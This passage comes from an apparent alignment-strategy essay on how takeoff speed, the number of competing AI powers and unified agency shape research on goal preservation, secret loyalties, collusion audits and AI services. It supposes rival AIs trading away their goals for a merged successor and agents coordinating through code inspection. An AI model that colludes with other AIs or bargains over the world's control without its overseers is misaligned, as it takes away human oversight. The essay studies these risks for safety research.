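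**If there are several poles**, the argument for preserving goals can fail even for an agent that reasons perfectly. Suppose two equally powerful AIs each value a world run entirely by their own goal at 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning a damaged world worth 60, so the expected value is 30. If they both replace themselves with a successor that gives each goal half of the world, each gets 50. Each AI therefore does better by its current goal if it gives that goal up for a compromise. This is roughly what the two AIs in *AI 2027* do. A rival might also threaten whatever an agent values, so a fixed, widely known goal could be a disadvantage.

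The question about stability still applies, but to all the agents together. Critch and Krueger mention work by Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) on programs that can read each other's code. Each program might cooperate only if the other's code is identical to its own. Neither then gains from rewriting itself, because the other would stop cooperating. Here the agents keep their properties because of how each would respond to a change in the other, rather than because each is protecting its own goal.

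**If AI services drive the takeoff**, there may be no overall goal to preserve. A service that writes a better translation program only has to pass on the limits on what the program may do, not a plan for the world. The question becomes whether those limits, and the good behaviour of the whole collection of services, will survive as developers replace the parts. The 2020 paper on agents that make mistakes names AI services and "tool AI" as alternatives to the kind of system it studies. The question of preserving a goal would return if the service that manages all the others developed lasting aims of its own, as Ngo feared.

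This project depends most on unified agency. A slow takeoff mostly changes the method, and having several powers changes the right answer. The same check gives different results for other projects.

| Project | If takeoff is slow rather than fast | Number of poles | Unified agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing agents that preserve their goals | Trials can replace some proofs | Simplest with one | Required |
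| Checking models for secret loyalties | Checks can improve between models | One or several | Not required |
| Making promises between powers believable | Governments can take part | Several | Not required |
| Auditing collusion among AI agents | Auditors can learn from real cases | One or several | Not required |
| Predicting what a collection of services will do | Researchers can observe real collections | One or several | The project assumes there are none |

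A slow takeoff would not make any of these projects pointless. Takeoff speed mainly affects how much researchers must finish before takeoff, while polarity and unified agency can change which questions they should ask.

### Keeping the classic assumptions on purpose

A researcher who has done all this might still decide to assume a fast takeoff by a single agent. One good reason is simplicity. Critch and Krueger call aligning one AI with one person the "first and simplest prerequisite" for using very intelligent AI safely. If nobody can do that, more complicated arrangements of people and AIs are very unlikely to work. A researcher can make this assumption without believing it, as physicists do when they leave out friction.

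Another reason is to prepare for the worst case. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff would frighten far more people into working on safety, perhaps producing hundreds of times as much work. An extra hour of safety work today would therefore matter more if takeoff were fast, because there would be so little other safety work.

A rough calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a slow takeoff would attract 100 times as much safety work as a fast one, and that the value of an extra hour of work is inversely proportional to the total. If the chance of a fast takeoff is only 5 percent, an hour preparing for it is worth about five times as much as an hour preparing for a slow one. The two hours are worth the same if the chance is about 1 percent.

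The calculation assumes that early work would be equally relevant in both cases, which is doubtful. A commenter on the essay thought that fast takeoff was too unlikely to deserve most of the attention, and that the first people to work on slow takeoffs might have an unusually large influence on how society handled them. The reply was that the right focus depends on how likely each case is and how much difference the work would make, but nobody in the discussion had figures for either.

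The classic story is the worst case only for speed, so assuming the full bundle "to be safe" is optimistic about everything that could go wrong between AIs. A fast takeoff leaves researchers the least time, so a method that works there should usually work with more time. But assuming a single agent with no rivals avoids the problems that arise between AIs. A method that works for one agent may fail completely with a hundred, as the driving experiment showed.

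Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that people should assume a fast takeoff only in technical work, because decisions about strategy can change how fast takeoff is. Their example is AI modelled on the human brain, which might be very hard to understand. That would make it a bad choice if takeoff were certain to be fast. But it may also be hard for such an AI to improve itself, so choosing it could make a fast takeoff less likely. Somebody advising a government on which kind of AI to fund has to consider this effect, although a theorist can ignore it while working on a proof.
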